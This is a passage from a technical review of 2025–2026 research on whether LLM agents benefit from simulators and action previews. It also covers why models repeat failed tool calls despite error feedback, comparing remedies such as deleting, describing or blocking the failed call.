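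| Model | No simulator | Optional | Forced | Episodes with a call (optional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 22 | 4 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 36 | 30 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41 | 43 | 16 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 48 | 38 | 21 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42 | 38 | 27 | 66 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35 | 27 | 23 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20 | 20 | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40 | 34 | 24 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37 | 33 | 24 | 22 |

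With the optional simulator, six models lost 4 to 8 points and only the two GPT-5 models improved. The usage rates imply 684 episodes per model. GPT-5 solved about 64 tasks it had failed without the simulator and failed about 58 it had solved, so its gain could easily be due to chance. Llama-4-Maverick newly solved about 79 tasks and newly failed about 134, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

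Qian and colleagues ran each task once per mode. They counted every change from failure to success as the simulator helping and every change from success to failure as the simulator harming. Many of these changes had nothing to do with the simulator. Qwen2.5-VL-72B called it in only one of 300 Navigation episodes, yet its result changed in 93 of them, 46 for the better and 47 for the worse. GPT-5 never called the video generator on the picture questions in 3DSRBench, but 6.9% of its answers changed from wrong to right and 6.5% from right to wrong. These figures reflect variation between runs and perhaps the longer prompt.

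Across all the picture questions, access to the video generator changed each model's average accuracy by about a point at most. Six of the nine models called it on fewer than 2% of questions. The two Llama models called it on about 37%, but this didn't improve their accuracy. The models may often have been right not to call it. On a different set of visual questions, *When and How Much to Imagine* (2026) found that a model answered 54% correctly without imagined views, and that the views helped in only 14% of cases.

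### Previews used up turns

Each episode had a limit of 15 turns, and a preview counted as a turn. In the published algorithm, each pass through the loop either simulates or acts, and the results confirm this. In Sokoban, Qwen2.5-VL-7B under forced use always used all 15 turns and averaged exactly 8 simulator calls per episode. Strict alternation starting with a preview would give the same count, with 8 previews and 7 turns for acting.

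Subtracting the average number of calls from the average number of turns gives the turns each model had left for real actions.

| Model | No simulator | Optional | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.3 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 8.7 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.2 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 8.6 | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 9.6 | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.3 | 9.9 | 6.7 |
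| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 8.2 | 8.4 | 3.7 |

The lost turns probably explain much of the damage from forcing models to use the simulator. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini had the fewest turns left for acting and lost the most, 23 and 25 points. GPT-5 complied least with the instruction to simulate, kept almost all its turns for acting and lost 9 points. On the picture questions, where a forced call did not take the place of an action, models lost between 0 and 4 points.

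Qian and colleagues reject this explanation, arguing that step counts did not differ meaningfully between modes. But their figures show that GPT-5-mini averaged 7.2 turns per episode without the simulator and 13.3 when forced to use it. Including previews in the total also hides the loss of real actions.

The limit explains less of the losses when the simulator is optional. Llama-4-Maverick called the simulator almost five times per episode and had 2.6 fewer turns for acting. But GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B had slightly more turns for acting than before and still lost 4 points each.

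Most models finish FrozenLake quickly, so it gives some idea of what happens when turns are plentiful. GPT-5 solved 49 of 64 games without the simulator, 57 when the simulator was optional and 58 when it was forced to use it. With forced use, it needed fewer than six turns on average. Having spare turns did not ensure that the simulator helped. GPT-4o's success rate was 58% in all three modes, and GPT-5-mini's fell from 86% without the simulator to 67% with forced use.

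### Why more calls went with less success

Across the agent tasks, episodes with more simulator calls succeeded less often. Qian and colleagues plausibly interpret repeated calls as a sign of confusion, but the pattern would appear even if previews did no harm.

Failed episodes can contain more simulator calls than successful ones for three reasons. First, an episode ends when the agent succeeds, so an agent that reaches the goal on its second turn can have made at most one call, while a failed episode may continue to turn 15 and include many. Second, hard tasks give an agent more reason to ask for a preview and are more likely to end in failure. Third, the episodes come from different models, and Llama-4-Maverick called the simulator often and failed often on tasks that GPT-5 usually solved with few calls.

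Simulator calls could still cause failures by using up turns or filling the prompt with images. To measure this effect, an experimenter would have to randomly assign the number of permitted previews and compare the same model's results on the same tasks.

### What to ask, how to read the answer, when to act

Qian and colleagues divide the agents' difficulties into three kinds, which they call failures in governing input, meaning and action. They read 60 cases by hand, listed reasons why the simulator helped or hurt, and had GPT-4o assign reasons to the remaining cases. GPT-4o's main reason matched the human one in 82% of the 60 cases. This is only moderate support, because the list came from those same cases and some of the changes it was meant to explain were due to chance.

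A failure of input occurs when the agent simulates unnecessarily, skips a preview it needs, or asks a useless question. The prompts include an example of a useful question for PrimitiveSkill. The agent has the coordinates of two cubes but does not know which is red, so it simulates picking up the cube at the first position. It can then tell which cube is where from the colour of the one in the gripper. Previewing a move whose result the agent already knows also uses a turn but provides no new information.

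On the picture questions, the main problem was that models misread the simulated outcomes. The model describes a change vaguely, the video generator produces something ambiguous, and the model draws the wrong conclusion from it. An exact copy of the environment avoids the ambiguous output, but the agent still has to work out from an image whether a box has moved closer to its target or become stuck in a corner.

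In agent tasks, the most common failures came after the preview, when agents kept replanning without making progress or repeated the same actions. Under forced use, GPT-4o-mini made an average of 13.9 simulator calls per Navigation episode. Episodes averaged 14.7 turns, so less than one turn was left for moving. Alternating previews with actions would have left about seven. The prompt may have encouraged the repeated calls, since the model was instructed to simulate again if it was uncertain about the result.

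The wording of the prompts probably also affected how the models treated the results. The prompts described the simulator as "predictive, not authoritative", although in the agent tasks it was an exact copy. A model that trusted its own judgment over a preview was therefore partly following instructions.

### Confirming one plan or comparing several

Agents mostly used the simulator to check a plan they already favoured. On the picture questions, this sometimes ruled out a bad answer, but it could also reinforce a wrong one. For example, a model might wrongly believe that a chair appears further left in a second photograph because the chair moved. If it asks the video generator to move the chair to the left, the result looks like the second photograph and seems to confirm the mistake.

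Bayes' rule gives the strength of this evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(video | chair moved) / P(video | chair did not move)

The generator draws whatever the model requests. Suppose it produces a convincing leftward movement 90% of the time whether or not the chair really moved. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the output should not change the odds that the chair moved. A model that becomes more confident is wrongly treating the output it requested as evidence.

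The model can avoid this by comparing explanations. It could also request a video in which the camera turns right and the chair stays still, then check which video's final frame better matches the second photograph, for instance in the position of the table. Qian and colleagues recommend this procedure but did not test it.

A preview from an exact copy of the environment is safer, because it can show that the plan fails. If the agent simulates a step to the right and sees itself fall into a hole, it learns that the step is a mistake, even though it tested only the action it preferred. But as with any revision of a single draft, it cannot learn that another route is shorter.

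Language models also tend to test ideas they already favour when no simulator is involved. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) adapted a 1960 psychology experiment in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples. Someone who suspects "even numbers" and tries 8, 10, 12 will hear "yes" and learn little, because the actual rule is any increasing sequence. Trying 1, 2, 3 would also get a "yes", which would expose the mistake. Language models given similar puzzles also preferred triples that fitted their current guess, and the models that did so less tended to find the rule more often.

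Two changes to the prompt reduced this preference. One told the model to make each test the opposite of an earlier one in some respect, and the other told it to track two complementary rules at once. Across six models that reason at length before answering, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%. Across five that answer directly, the average rose from 19% to 25% with the first prompt but fell to 13% with the second. The prompts in Qian and colleagues' experiment encouraged this preference by asking the model to explain what it hoped to confirm and by simulating only a single plan in every worked example.

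Comparing several simulated actions requires extra model calls. In the version that *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) describes, a planner proposes K actions, simulates each and then chooses one, which takes K + 2 model calls per step, or seven for five actions. If previews counted toward a limit of 15 turns, an agent that simulated three options before each action could act only three times. The gain from comparison also depends on the simulator. Ni and colleagues found that in Diplomacy, comparing more candidates with a flawed predictor raised the predicted gain but not the actual gain.

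### What free information is worth

Decision theory provides a standard for judging these results. Let U(a) be how well things turn out after action a, and let x be what a simulator returns. An ideal decision-maker without x picks the action with the highest expected U. With x, it can pick a different action for each possible x. On average, the second cannot be worse:

maxₐ E[U(a)] ≤ E[ maxₐ E[U(a) | x] ]

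The inequality holds because the agent could ignore x and choose the same action as before, which would give it the left side. It switches only when x makes another action better in expectation, so on average it does at least as well. The difference between the two sides is the value of the information.

Qian and colleagues illustrate their set-up with an agent locked in a room, which can try to break a metal door or crawl through a vent. Suppose exactly one of these works and the agent gives the vent a 60% chance. Without a simulator, it takes the vent and escapes 60% of the time. With one exact preview it always escapes, a gain of 40 percentage points. Even if the preview takes time that lowers the chance of escape by 10 points, the agent should use it. If the agent was already 95% sure of the vent, the preview could add only 5 points, less than the 10 lost to the delay, so the agent should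 skip it. An agent should seek evidence only when the expected gain exceeds the loss from seeking it, a rule that *ToolGate* (2026) applies to tool calls in general, citing a 1966 article by the decision theorist Ronald Howard.

The result holds only on average, so a preview may still do harm in a single case. It also assumes that the agent knows how reliable x is and draws the right conclusions from it. The simulator doesn't have to be accurate, because an ideal agent would give a poor one little weight. But the agent must be able to get the information without giving anything up, and in this experiment each preview used up a turn.

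Results under forced use are therefore weak evidence of how well the models reason. Even an ideal agent forced to call the simulator could have done worse than one without it, because the calls left it fewer turns. Losses with an optional simulator are better evidence, because an ideal agent that knew the rules could have declined every call and lost nothing. Llama-4-Maverick's drop from 35% to 27% shows that it fell short of this standard, but not why. It may have misread the images, or read them correctly but spent too many turns on them. The prompts gave the number of actions that fit into one turn but not the limit of 15 turns, so the models could not properly judge whether a call was worth the turns it used.

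A cleaner test would not count previews toward the turn limit and would tell the model that the simulator is an exact copy of the environment. Any reliable drop in performance would then come from how the model uses the simulated outcomes, including distraction by the extra text and images.

### Newer models with a simulator

Later tests come closer to these conditions. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026), twelve models played Chinese chess endgames against a strong engine. The models could try out sequences of moves on a copy of the board without using up any of the 40 moves allowed in the game. Seven of the twelve requested a simulation in at least 290 of their 357 games, so reluctance to call the tool was no longer the main problem.

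Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then replayed positions they had previously won, three times each, with and without the simulator. Without it, Gemini's success rate fell from 48.3% to 33.3% and GPT-5.5's from 39.7% to 25.4%, which is nine fewer wins for each model. The drop was statistically significant only for GPT-5.5. The models had first won these positions with the simulator available, so the choice of positions may also have favoured the simulator.

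Chai and colleagues found no link between heavy simulator use and success. Simulation made up 45% of the commands from Gemini, the best model, and 44% of those from DeepSeek V3.2, which won 0.3% of its games. The simulator follows the rules exactly, but the model has to supply the opponent's moves, so a simulated line can be legal and still irrelevant. When a model played the first move of a line it had checked, the opposing engine's reply differed from the expected one 49.3% of the time. Some of the expected replies may have been just as good, but the game still departed from the line the model had checked. GPT-5.5 simulated only one move in 72% of its accepted calls, which avoids guessing the reply but doesn't show what follows.

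In *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an agent in a simulated financial market about to crash must either make an indebted trader sell early or place a standing order to buy. It can first compare both measures in a laboratory version of the market, which has the same structure but different random events. The researchers then run both measures in the target market and calculate the regret, which is the difference in result between the better measure and the one the agent chose.

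Access to the laboratory lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's average regret over 48 decisions from 8.9 to 3.8 and raised the number of best choices from 30 to 37. Up to eight tests were free, and Luna ran 4.7 on average. Regret also fell, to 6.5, in a placebo condition where the tool always returned the same report from an unrelated market, with the measured effects set to zero. The difference between the placebo and the laboratory could be due to chance, so part of the gain may have come from reading any description of a crash.

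In an earlier round on other markets, a simple rule that read the full laboratory results and took the better measure was right in 46 of 48 cases. GPT-5.5 used the results almost as well, choosing correctly in 45 cases with the laboratory and 31 without it. Luna was right in 39 with the laboratory and 36 without it. The models received summaries, while the rule had more exact figures, so Luna's nine missed cases with the laboratory may not all be errors of reasoning.

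Deciding when to call a simulator is a separate ability, which *NoeVera* (2026) measured on 48 tasks, only 12 of which needed one. When the system called the simulator every time, a judge's quality score rose from 0.48 to 0.74 on those 12 tasks but fell from 0.68 to 0.62 on the other 36, where an ideal reader would have ignored the unneeded results. When the system chose for itself, it called the simulator on 10 of the 12 tasks and about 3 of the 36. It kept 97% of the quality on the 12 tasks while using 27% of the simulator time.

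In other tests from 2026, models were worse at judging when extra information or a tool call was worthwhile. Agents in *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) failed to judge whether more information was worth gathering before they acted, even in simple settings, but did better when given explicit estimates of their uncertainty. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that models, including GPT-5.5, still make poor decisions about individual tool calls when weighing need, benefit and price. In *SIRIS* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol judged flawed simulation results better than the other models did, so the newest models may be better at discounting a bad simulator. For models that call a simulator too often or too rarely, *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) proposes training the agent to decide for itself when to simulate.

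## Why models repeat a failed action or resist feedback

Agents often repeat a drafted command even after a simulator has shown that it fails. The prompt at that point contains both the draft and its outcome, as in "Your draft was 'go to garbagecan 1'. It would return 'Nothing happens.'" *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model made the same tool call, with the same arguments, at least three times in a row in 12.4% of its runs, and another model did so in 28.9%.

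A model may repeat a failed action because it doesn't identify the outcome as bad. Even if it does, it may repeat the action because language models tend to reproduce text already in the prompt. A clearer error message could help in the first case but not in the second, where the designer would have to keep the text of the failed action out of the prompt.

### Measuring the effect of a failure record

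In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) separated these two explanations in small models, using two environments. One was a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages, where the agent acted by writing calls such as find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann'). In the other, the model had to repair short Python functions, and the Python interpreter returned the error. Gumaan ran the tool-call test on six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and also ran the repair test on the three smallest.

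A program created the failed actions by breaking correct ones, for instance by renaming an argument so that the call read find_contact(contact_name='Dana Bergmann'). Every model therefore saw the same failures, and none of the failed calls came from the models themselves. Gumaan then compared how likely each model was to write the failed call before and after the prompt recorded the failure. This difference is the corrective gain:

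G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o)

C is the prompt before the attempt, a is the failed call, o is the error message, and π is the model's probability of writing the whole call. The unit is the nat, and adding one nat to a log probability multiplies the probability by about 2.7. If the record works as intended, the failed call becomes less likely and G is positive.

G was negative on average for all six models, and negative on at least 90% of the individual tool-call items for each model. It averaged −17.4 nats for tool calls and −73.6 nats for program repair, where the actions are much longer. In both environments, G was about −1 nat per token, so each token of the failed action became almost three times as likely on average.

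### Copying and meaning

To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one, n, such as "Call recorded." The prompt still contained the failed call but no longer indicated that it had failed. The effect then splits into two terms:

copying = log π(a | C, a, n) − log π(a | C)

meaning = log π(a | C, a, o) − log π(a | C, a, n)

−G = copying + meaning

Suppose the call with the wrong argument name has a log-probability of −20 before the attempt, −10 after "Call recorded." and −6 after the actual error message. The copying term is −10 − (−20) = 10, the meaning term is −6 − (−10) = 4, and G is −14. The log-probabilities are invented, but they give terms close to the averages for Qwen2.5-0.5B. If the model had learned from the error message, the meaning term would be negative, and it would have to be below −10 to outweigh the copying.

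The table gives the averages for tool calls, in nats. (The terms for Qwen3 and Llama do not add up exactly in the published figures.)

| Model | Corrective gain | Copying | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −23.9 | 21.7 | 2.2 |
| SmolLM2-360M | −18.6 | 16.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −13.9 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −21.5 | 18.3 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −12.4 | 9.4 | 3.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −13.9 | 11.7 | 2.2 |

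Copying accounts for 83% of the total. The meaning term is small, but it is positive rather than negative, since the error message made the failed call slightly more likely than the neutral message did. Gumaan suggests this is because the error message names the tool and the argument again. Another possible reason is that "Call recorded." sounds as if the step is finished, whereas an error means the model still has to make some version of the same call. In program repair, the meaning term was slightly negative, so the interpreter's message discouraged the failed code, but far too weakly to offset the copying.

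A correct call usually shares most of its text with the failed one, so copying should make both more likely. The correct call's log-probability rose by 4.3 nats on average, but the failed call's rose four times as much.

In a further test with SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, the models were about as likely to repeat a failed call after a bare error category as after a long message that named the right argument. Quoting the failed call again inside the error message, as many programs do, made a repeat 0.7 nats more likely, and a second identical failure added 3.3 nats. When the prompt recorded the failure of a different wrong call instead, the original wrong call was 13.7 nats less likely than under the standard record. The models' tendency to repeat a call therefore depends mostly on which call is in the prompt, and much less on the failure itself.

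### How often the model would repeat the call

Gumaan also converted the log-probabilities into a probability of repeating the failed call, considering only four possible actions: the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. Averaged over the six models, the failed call's probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. The probability after the attempt ranged from 0.25 for Llama-3.2-1B to 0.88 for SmolLM2-135M.

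The 54% figure covers only these four calls, and a model can write many other things, so it is not the rate at which a model would repeat the failed call. When the models wrote the most likely token at each step, they reproduced the failed call exactly on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the attempt. Nearly all of these repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models, which had rates of 43%, 41% and 27%. The rate was 3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and zero for Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B. The shift toward the failed call is general among these models, but in this test it produced many exact repeats in only one family.

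The 0% before the attempt also reflects the design, because a program wrote the failed calls and none of them was the call a model would have made by itself. In a real run, the model has just chosen the failed call itself, so that call was likely from the start. Testing whether a failure record makes a repeat more or less likely in that situation requires agents that make their own mistakes.

### The trend with size

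Larger models in the same family copied less but did not make better use of the error message. From SmolLM2-135M to SmolLM2-1.7B, the copying term fell from 21.7 to 11.7 nats, while the meaning term stayed at about 2. The evidence for this trend comes only from SmolLM2, because the test included only one model from each of the other families.

Gumaan rejects the estimate that corrective gain reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters. The estimate comes from a line fitted through all six models, the largest of which had only 1.7 billion parameters, and leaving out one model at a time moves it anywhere from 20 to 79 billion.

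### Comparing the remedies

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B act by itself on 24 office tasks, with up to six steps per task. The model always chose its most likely token. Besides the standard record, which keeps the failed call and its error, there were four remedies:

- The program replaces the failed call with a short description that names the tool and the kind of error, such as an unknown argument name in a call to find_contact, but does not quote the call.
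- The program blocks the exact text of the failed call while the model is writing.
- The prompt tells the model not to repeat a failed call.
- The program deletes the failed call and its error from the prompt.

| What happens after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard record | 10 | 31% | 7 |
| Description | 8 | 16% | 2 |
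| Blocking | 10 | 8% | 3 |
| Description and blocking | 8 | 7% | 1 |
| Instruction | 14 | 24% | 4 |
| Deletion | 8 | 80% | 16 |

Describing a failed attempt instead of quoting it removes the text that the model would copy. Across the six models, this eliminated 76% of the negative gain on tool calls. In program repair, it made the gain positive, meaning the failure record helped. The wording of the description contributed little, since a bare "[attempt 1 failed]" reduced repetition at least as much. But the model still needs information about what went wrong to write a better call, and a description can omit the detail that would have revealed the mistake.

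Blocking leaves the prompt unchanged and prevents only an exact repeat of the failed call. The correct call often begins the same way, so the program blocks only the last token. In one task, the model tried to save a converted distance with write_file(path='reports/conversion.md', content=str(54.6806)), which the tool rejected. With the standard record, the model wrote this call five times in a row. With blocking, it wrote the same call but added an extra argument containing part of the error message. The closing bracket was probably blocked, so the model continued with a comma. A call like this counts as new, so the 8% makes blocking look more effective than it was.

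In the fixed tests, the instruction had no measurable effect on how likely the model was to repeat a failed call. In the free runs, the repeat rate was slightly lower, but the difference could be due to chance. The model solved four more tasks with the instruction, a gain with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 33 percentage points. Gumaan offers no firm explanation. The instruction also tells the model to change the call before trying again, which may have made it more careful in general.

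Neither describing nor blocking the failed call raised the number of solved tasks. Fewer repeats gave the model more chances to try other actions, but a model of this size often could not produce a better one. In 18% of its actions, it wrote ordinary sentences instead of the required call.

### Why deletion did worst

Deleting the failure restores the exact prompt that led to it. A model that always picks its most likely token then writes the same call again, and the program deletes it again, until the steps run out. If this starts at the second of six steps, four of the run's five failed calls are repeats, which matches the measured rate of 80%. Under deletion, the agent solved 8 of the 24 tasks and ended in a loop on the other 16, so it seems never to have recovered from a failure.

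This comparison also weakens the claim in the paper's title. When the failed call was the model's own first choice, recording the failure made the model less likely to repeat it. Repeats made up 31% of the model's failed calls when the failure stayed in the prompt and 80% when it was deleted. The fixed tests gave the opposite result because they used calls that the models would not have made, which became likely only after they appeared in the prompt. The standard record therefore does not backfire compared with no record, but it does worse than a record that leaves out the text of the call.

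Gumaan's practical rule is that the prompt must change after a failure, and that the change must not be the failed action itself. Evidence from a mechanical puzzle fits the first half of this rule. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) describes an agent that has to unlock a set of joints in the right order. When it tries a locked joint, nothing moves, so it sees the same state again and tends to repeat the attempt. Runs with noisier observations had fewer of these loops, and loops correlated negatively with success (−0.69). The noise may have helped by making each prompt slightly different.

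### When deletion helps

Deleting failures is nevertheless standard advice, and under other conditions it works. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) gives the reasoning in a simple model. A task needs T tool calls in a row, and each fails with probability ε₀ in a clean prompt and ε₁, which is higher, in a prompt that contains a failed attempt. The chance that a whole attempt succeeds is then

(1 − ε₀)ᵀ in a clean prompt and (1 − ε₁)ᵀ after a failure.

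Gumaan cites a fit to software engineering tasks in which the error rate per call was 7.1 times higher with a failure in the prompt (ε₁) than without one (ε₀). If ε₀ is 1%, an attempt of ten calls would succeed 90% of the time with a clean prompt, but only 48% of the time with a failure in the prompt. However, the formula assumes that a clean retry is an independent attempt with the same chance of success, which is true only if the model samples its actions with some randomness. At temperature 0, a clean retry repeats the failed attempt and fails again.

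In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) tested whether deleting failed actions from an agent's record helps it complete tasks in ALFWorld. They used Qwen3-8B, which is almost five times as large as Gumaan's largest model. They stopped the agent partway through a task, edited its record and let it continue from the same state with the same number of steps left. Deleting one failed action and its error raised the success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 percentage points. Deleting two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points, but in a different set of runs, where the agent had failed at least twice and may already have been in a loop.

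A difference in procedure probably explains the opposite results. Wang and colleagues edited the record once, and the agent might have taken other actions between the failure and the edit, so the new prompt was not necessarily the one that had produced the mistake. In the office tasks, the program deleted every failure immediately, which restored that prompt.

Wang and colleagues also inserted failures that had never happened. Adding one useless command with its error message lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 points, and adding three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Much of the drop came from the extra text, since neutral turns of the same length also lowered the rate. The failures lowered it by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than the neutral turns did. This is the closest existing test to the CD example, because the inserted commands left the house unchanged, just as going to garbagecan 1 does. The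 results suggest that a record of failures still harms an 8-billion-parameter model, but much less than one might expect from the results for the smallest models.

### Wrong drafts in larger models

In question answering, much stronger models have the same problem. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave eleven reasoning models hard problems and an incorrect solution to each, and told the models to check it before writing their own. On 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% without the incorrect solution to 18.8% with it. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 81.7%, and by less than one point on a similar set from 2024.

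Cheng and colleagues then labelled the solution as incorrect and warned against copying its answer. Accuracy still fell well below that of a fresh attempt on most tests. They looked for the reason in the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to get 24. They represented each solution as a tree and compared two solutions by counting the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Models that had seen a wrong solution wrote answers closer to it than their fresh attempts were, even when the prompt said it was wrong. So blocking the exact text of a failed answer would not prevent a model from repeating the idea behind it.

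An earlier mistake can strongly bias a model toward repeating it. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that when seven open-weight models were shown wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, more than 75% of their own wrong answers repeated one they had been shown. If the prompt contained one wrong answer, choosing at random among three wrong options would repeat it 33% of the time. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer, even a wrong one.

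*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models that answer directly make more errors in a long task after seeing their own earlier errors, but Qwen3 models that reason first do not, even when every earlier answer in the prompt is wrong. This seems to conflict with *Contextual Drag*, where reasoning models did worse after seeing wrong drafts. The difference is probably that the earlier errors in a long task concern earlier steps, which the model can recompute or ignore, while a wrong draft, such as a rejected action, addresses the problem the model still has to solve.

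### Feedback written with the answer in view

An outcome such as "Nothing happens." contains little information, so a model might fail to improve because it doesn't know what to do instead. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, tested models with much better feedback. When a model answered a question incorrectly, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake. GPT-4.1 mini could see the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, but a filter removed the final answer from its explanation. The first model then tried again with all its earlier answers and the feedback on them in the prompt. This continued until the answer was right, for up to ten rounds.

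Jiang and colleagues tested five models (Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking) on nine tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and arithmetic. They compared the models' scores with a target, the accuracy a model would have reached if it had used all the feedback successfully. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, after which scores levelled off below the target. Even the best models finished 15 to 25 points below the target on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

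The feedback helped a great deal. Llama-4-Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME when it received explanations of its mistakes, 26.7 points (eight problems) higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA it scored 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points.

The GPQA scores also show that the models repeated wrong answers. Each question has four options, so a model that never chose the same wrong option twice would find the right one by its fourth attempt, even by guessing. After ten rounds of feedback saying only that its answer was wrong, Llama-4-Maverick had solved about 86% of the questions. Unless the grader could not read some of its answers, the model must have repeated a wrong option on every remaining question. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in their multiple-choice tasks, where models often kept to one or two options for many rounds.

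OpenAI's o4-mini classified the questions that the Claude models never solved. Depending on the task and model, it attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to the model not following good feedback, and most of the rest to bad feedback. But a model that doesn't follow good feedback may be ignoring the correction, or it may be trying to apply it and failing because the calculation is too hard. In multiplication with base-16 numbers, no model exceeded 20% accuracy after ten rounds, even though the feedback included intermediate results. This looks more like an inability to do the arithmetic than a case of ignoring feedback.

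When Jiang and colleagues asked the models whether they understood the feedback and would update their view of the problem, the models answered yes more than 95% of the time. In one geometry problem, Llama-4-Scout correctly explained why its assumption about a region's shape was wrong, then made the same assumption and gave the same answer. A model's claim to have understood an outcome is therefore poor evidence that its next action will change.

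### Causes considered and ruled out

Jiang and colleagues tested three explanations based on the questions themselves, and the results supported none of them. Models were no more resistant to feedback on questions about well-known subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Harder problems did not produce more resistance either. Llama-4-Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit. The three Llama models mostly failed on different questions, so the resistance did not come from some questions being impossible to correct. Of the GPQA questions that at least one of the three never solved, all three failed on only 7%.

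The evidence on confidence is less clear, and the paper's conclusion changed. One version lists overconfidence among the causes ruled out, while the published abstract names high confidence as a predictor of resistance. The two conclusions correspond to different measures. The probability that a model gave to its first answer predicted improvement poorly. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, predicted it better:

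H = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

Here c is a group of answers that agree, and P(c) is its share of the probability over 50 sampled answers. H is 0 if all 50 agree and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two answers. When H was near 0, almost none of the wrong answers improved over the rounds of feedback, compared with 40% to 80% when H was higher.

The link between low entropy and resistance to feedback probably comes partly from how entropy was measured, because Jiang and colleagues sampled the 50 answers after the model had read the feedback. A model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times at that point has already failed to use the feedback, so its low entropy may be a sign of the resistance rather than a cause.

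Copying is another possible cause, but they did not isolate it. Each round added another wrong answer to the prompt in full, much like the repeated failures in Gumaan's test, and no condition removed these answers while keeping the feedback. The results of the remedies they tried are consistent with copying but do not prove it. Raising the temperature in each round hardly helped. Sampling 25 answers and discarding those the model had already tried, which is similar to blocking a failed call, worked better, but scores stayed below the target.

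The design could not show whether feedback does harm, because the program used the correct answers to decide which questions to repeat. A model never had to reconsider an answer it had gotten right, so accuracy could only rise or stay the same from one round to the next. But an agent that previews its actions reads an outcome for good drafts as well as bad ones, so it might abandon a good one.

A later experiment shows that outside feedback helps despite this resistance. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large and a small model revised 2,000 answers containing deliberate flaws, with and without feedback that described the problem. With feedback, the large model fixed 95.6% of the flaws, up from 86.3%, and the small model fixed 77.9%, up from 42.7%. These were single revisions of planted flaws, which should be easier to fix than mistakes that a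 model has made ten times.

### From real failures to simulated ones

None of these experiments tested an agent that revises an action after a simulated failure. The prompts presented Gumaan's calls and the ALFWorld commands as actions the agent had already taken, and the other experiments mostly used questions and answers. The copying term should also apply to simulated failures, because it depends on the text in the prompt and not on whether the action happened. A revision prompt that quotes the draft contains the text that small models tend to copy. But it presents the draft as a proposal, which a model may treat differently from its own past action.

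Copying also matters less if the model does not have to write the action. In Chen and Chen's experiment, the planner only rated actions, and "Nothing happens." did lower its rating of a useless move. A small model might therefore judge a bad draft correctly but still write it again when asked for a replacement.

A designer could avoid this by describing the problem without quoting the draft, with a message such as "You are already at the place you were about to go to." This would also help when the model receives a forecast without its draft, as may happen in WorldEvolver. In ALFWorld, however, the prompt often lists the permitted commands, so the model could still copy the rejected one from there. The program could remove that command from the list.

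The program would have to remove the action only temporarily, because going to garbagecan 1 is useless while the agent stands there but may be the right move again after the agent has left. The simulator may also be wrong. A real error proves that an action failed in that state, but if the simulator wrongly predicts failure, the program could block the correct action before the agent can try it and reveal the mistake.

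For a simulated failure, deletion would mean discarding the bad draft without telling the model and asking for another. At temperature 0, the model would return the same draft each time, so the program has to add something to the prompt or sample with some randomness. It is still an open question which of these works best after a simulated failure, and whether the answer differs for models above 8 billion parameters.

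## Wrong actions corrected, right actions spoiled

Revision can correct many wrong actions and still lower accuracy, if it also spoils enough right ones.

### The break-even point

Let p be the share of drafts that are right, c the correction rate and b the breakage rate. A share 1 − p of the drafts is wrong, and revision corrects a fraction c of them. The other drafts, a share p, are right, and revision spoils a fraction b of them. So

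accuracy after revision = p + (1 − p)c − pb

Revision helps if (1 − p)c is larger than pb, or equivalently if

c / b > p / (1 − p)

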